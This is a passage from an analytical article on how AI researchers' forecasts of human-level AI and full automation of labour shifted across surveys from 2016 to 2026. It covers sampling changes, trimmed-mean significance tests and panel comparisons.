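| FAOL, 10% | 20 | 28 | 14 |
| FAOL, 50% | 122 (or 120) | 142 | 93 |

### From 2016 to 2022

In its first report on the 2022 survey, AI Impacts wrote that the HLMI timeline had "become about eight years shorter in the six years since 2016". The time from survey to forecast date fell from 45 years to 37, but the date moved only two years, from 2061 to 2059. The later revision to 2060 reduced the change to one year.

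Both descriptions are accurate. Someone who consistently expects HLMI in 2061 will say "45 years" in 2016 and "39 years" in 2022. Six of the eight years are the time that passed between the surveys, and only the other two reflect a change in the expected date. A reader who takes "eight years shorter" to mean that researchers now expected HLMI eight years earlier overestimates the change by six years.

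The calendar date isn't a perfect measure of opinion either. HLMI didn't arrive between 2016 and 2022, so anyone who had given it some chance of doing so should have moved their date later. If $F(t)$ is the 2016 forecast for $t$ years ahead, the same forecast after six years without HLMI becomes

$$\frac{F(t) - F(6)}{1 - F(6)}$$

A gamma curve through the 2016 survey's 10% and 50% dates gives HLMI about a 6% chance of arriving by 2022. Updated for the fact that HLMI hadn't arrived by then, the forecast reaches 50% where the original reaches 53%, around 2065. By this measure, the 2022 respondents expected HLMI four or five years sooner than the 2016 forecast implied. But with 259 answers in one survey and 461 in the other, the standard error of the difference could be as much as 3.9 percentage points, or over four years on the date. The data therefore can't distinguish a shift of that size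 from no shift.

The FAOL dates moved in the other direction. The 50% date went from 2136 to 2164, a shift of 28 years (or 26 using the alternative 2016 figure of 2138), and the 10% date went from 2036 to 2050. AI Impacts hadn't yet analysed the FAOL answers when it announced the HLMI result. The announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), acknowledged that leaving them out biased the figure, since FAOL had produced "strikingly later estimates" in 2016.

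The FAOL shift is also uncertain. Only 97 people answered the question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so the standard error of the difference could be about six percentage points. The FAOL curve rises slowly, taking 59 years to go from 20% to 50% in Adamczewski's version of the 2023 forecast, or about half a point a year. At that rate, a six-point error would move the date by twelve years, and by more near the 50% mark, where the curve is flatter. Chance could therefore explain much of the 28-year shift.

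Grace and colleagues compared the forecasts for 18 narrower tasks with those for the 2016 versions and found that 15 had also moved later and three had moved earlier. The dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople were later than in 2016, while the date for AI researchers was earlier.

Task dates could move later without researchers becoming more pessimistic about progress. If the 2016 respondents expected a task by 2021 and nobody had managed it by 2022, the new date had to be later. A task whose date moved from 2026 to 2028 was expected to take ten years in 2016 but six in 2022. The evidence for 2016 to 2022 doesn't show a general move towards earlier dates, and the one-year change for HLMI is too small to interpret.

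### From 2022 to 2023

The second comparison covers only about fifteen months, so the date and the horizon change by nearly the same amount. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, and the horizon shortened by 14 years. The FAOL date moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116, which is also earlier than the 2016 survey's date. The dates for all four occupations moved earlier too.

Grace and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the change, using the people who had received the fixed-probabilities framing. They compared the number of years these people gave for a 50% chance in 2022 and in 2023. Since a few "never" answers would dominate an ordinary comparison of means, they used Yuen's test, which discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers in each group (often 20% at each end) and compares the means of the rest:

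$$T_Y = \frac{\bar{X}_1 - \bar{X}_2}{\sqrt{d_1 + d_2}}, \qquad d_j = \frac{(n_j - 1)\, s_j^2}{h_j (h_j - 1)}$$

Here $\bar{X}_j$ is the trimmed mean of group $j$, $n_j$ is the number of people in the group and $h_j$ is the number left after trimming. $s_j^2$ is the variance of the group's answers after they are winsorised at the trimming points. The denominator is the standard error of the difference. The team used a bootstrap version, which resamples the data to estimate how often a value of $T_Y$ this large would occur if the two groups had the same trimmed mean.

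The trimmed mean fell by 12.5 years for HLMI (95% interval 7.6 to 17.4 years, p = .0001) and by 37.5 years for FAOL (interval 13 to 62 years, p = .0052). These are differences between horizons, so a little over a year of each is the time between the surveys, which leaves about eleven years for HLMI.

The test also helps rule out an effect of data processing, because it uses people's own 50% answers without fitting gamma distributions or averaging curves. Trimming removes the most distant answers, so the difference in how "never" was coded in 2022 and 2023 should hardly matter.

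The other half of the sample supports the same conclusion, though less directly. Under the fixed-years framing, the 2023 horizon for HLMI was 34 years, shorter than the 37 years that Grace and colleagues cite for both framings combined in 2022. The difference is small, but the 2022 figure includes people who received the framing that produces earlier dates, so a comparison with the fixed-years half of the 2022 sample alone should show a larger fall.

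The task forecasts changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later. If each task had been equally likely to move either way, 21 or more would have moved earlier about 6% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence. On average, the forecasts moved 1.0 year earlier. Grace and colleagues give a standard error of 0.18 years for this shift, although their standard deviation of 2.0 years across 32 tasks implies 0.35. The shift is large relative to either standard error, but the same people answered about several tasks, so the tasks aren't fully independent.

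Yuen's test gives similar results. The horizons for seven of the 32 tasks changed significantly at the 5% level, and all seven became shorter. Chance alone would produce one or two significant changes. The largest of the seven was 6.1 years, for writing a bestselling novel or story. For many other tasks the horizon shortened by a year or two, which isn't much more than the time between the surveys.

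The estimates for distant milestones changed more. The trimmed mean for automating AI research fell by 22 years, and the trimmed mean for the occupation that each respondent expected to be among the last automated fell by 32. The estimate for truck drivers barely changed. Most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, so their estimates could not fall as far.

Grace and colleagues note that the year between the surveys included the launch of ChatGPT, two widely publicised open letters on AI safety and several governments' first moves towards regulation. These events could plausibly have led researchers to revise their forecasts, but the comparison can't show which of them mattered, or whether something else did.

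### Changes in the sample

The 2022 and 2023 surveys went to different people, so the average could have moved without anyone changing their mind. The most visible difference is that the 2023 survey recruited from six publication venues instead of two. Grace and colleagues checked the effect of this change in the 2023 data by comparing people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had published only at the four new venues. The two groups' 50% dates differed by a quarter of a year for HLMI and by 6.3 years for FAOL. Even if the whole difference carried over to the full sample, the new venues would explain almost none of the 13-year drop for HLMI and at most about an eighth of the 48-year drop for FAOL.

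Where respondents studied matters more. In 2023, those with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They made up 624 of the 1,609 people in the regional comparison, or 39%. If their share was much lower in 2022, its increase would explain some of the drop.

Grace and colleagues published these regional counts for 2023 but not for 2022, so the effect can only be bounded. It is roughly the increase in the Asian-educated share multiplied by the 11-year gap. In the most extreme case, with no Asian-educated respondents in 2022, the effect would be $0.39 \times 11 \approx 4.3$ years, and about nine of the 13 years would remain.

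The 2016 sample allows a more realistic estimate. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 survey for which all 352 of the 2016 respondents were recontacted. Of the 84 who replied, 14% had an Asian undergraduate degree, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply, so about 25% of the whole 2016 sample had one. If the 2022 share was similar, the increase to 39% would account for about 1.5 years of the drop. Doubling the regional gap would raise this to about three years.

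Other measured characteristics are unlikely to explain much more of the drop. In the 2023 data, neither respondents' time in the field nor their citation count had a significant effect on HLMI forecasts. But the two samples could still differ in ways that nobody measured. For example, 95% of respondents finished the survey in 2023, compared with 73% in 2022. The known changes in the sample can explain at most a few years of the drop, so a real shift in opinion is the most likely explanation for the rest.

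### Asking the same people again

A panel, in which the same people answer twice, avoids a changing sample. Zhang and colleagues matched 49 of the 2016 respondents with their 2019 answers. The panel received the original HLMI definition and the instruction to assume undisrupted science, and each person got the same framing as before. The panel's combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, so the time remaining until that date grew from 46 years to 57 in a little over three years.

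The change wasn't statistically significant, and a panel of this size could detect only a very large one. A panel gains precision when people's two answers are correlated, because differences between people then cancel out. With $n$ people, a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each survey and a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of the average change is

$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

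If $\sigma$ is at its maximum of 50 percentage points and the answers are uncorrelated, the panel of 49 people has a standard error of about ten points. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it to about seven. The fresh samples of 2022 and 2023, with 461 and 1,714 HLMI answers, give a standard error of at most 2.6 points. The panel would need a correlation of about 0.93 to match that.

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new sample of researchers who had published at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 289 of them gave usable forecasts of human-level AI. The 50% date was 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 survey, and the team concluded that opinion had been stable. The published date for the 2016 survey was 2061, but they reanalysed its answers using the median shape parameter and the median scale parameter across respondents instead of averaging probabilities. They had planned to average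 probabilities, and found that both methods gave nearly the same 50% date for their 2019 data.

The definitions in that comparison differ, however. The fresh sample gave dates for machines that can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is easier to satisfy than HLMI, which covers every task and requires a lower cost, so it should produce earlier dates. If it did, expectations moved later, as they did in the panel, even though the dates are similar. But the surveys don't show how much difference the definition made.

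For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts prepared a larger test of the same kind. It invited people who had completed the 2016 or 2019 surveys and gave them the questions they had answered before. The 2022 results page describes this "matched panel" but reports no results from it. Such results would help show whether the HLMI date stayed stable between 2016 and 2022 because individual opinions were stable or because opposing changes cancelled out.

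The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a larger, more recent panel. It compares the answers that 264 AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) gave in summer 2025 with those they gave in April and May 2026. They estimated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, not when human-level AI would arrive. On the scale they used, level 7 is a technology of the decade, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

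The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both times, new participants can't explain the increase. Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The result shows rising expectations of AI's impact, but it can't be converted into a number of years for HLMI.

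### After 2023

The 2047 date comes from researchers' answers in October 2023. AI Impacts has since published results from a 2024 edition, with 1,580 respondents who had published at leading AI venues. The announcement, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, gives no 50% date for HLMI or FAOL. Its title includes the phrase "sooner than we thought", which suggests another move towards earlier dates but doesn't specify which forecasts moved or by how much.

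The 2026 panel also answered a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the Forecasting Research Institute doesn't report an earlier answer to compare it with. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panel members would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

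These dates are for a different milestone from HLMI, although they are close to the 2023 HLMI date. The panel's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, and AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every such occupation. It can cost up to five times as much as human labour, while HLMI must be cheaper. These differences mostly make AGI easier to reach. But AGI must also be commercially available, and most of the panel must agree that it exists, whereas HLMI only has to be feasible.

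The 2050 date is also conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100. Multiplying the 80% chance of agreement by the 50% chance that it comes by 2050 gives about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050, although combining two medians this way is approximate. The date with a 50% chance overall would be several years later.

Even the 2026 answers may soon be out of date. The same experts forecast the length of software task, in human working time, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, and their median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, the evaluation group METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.
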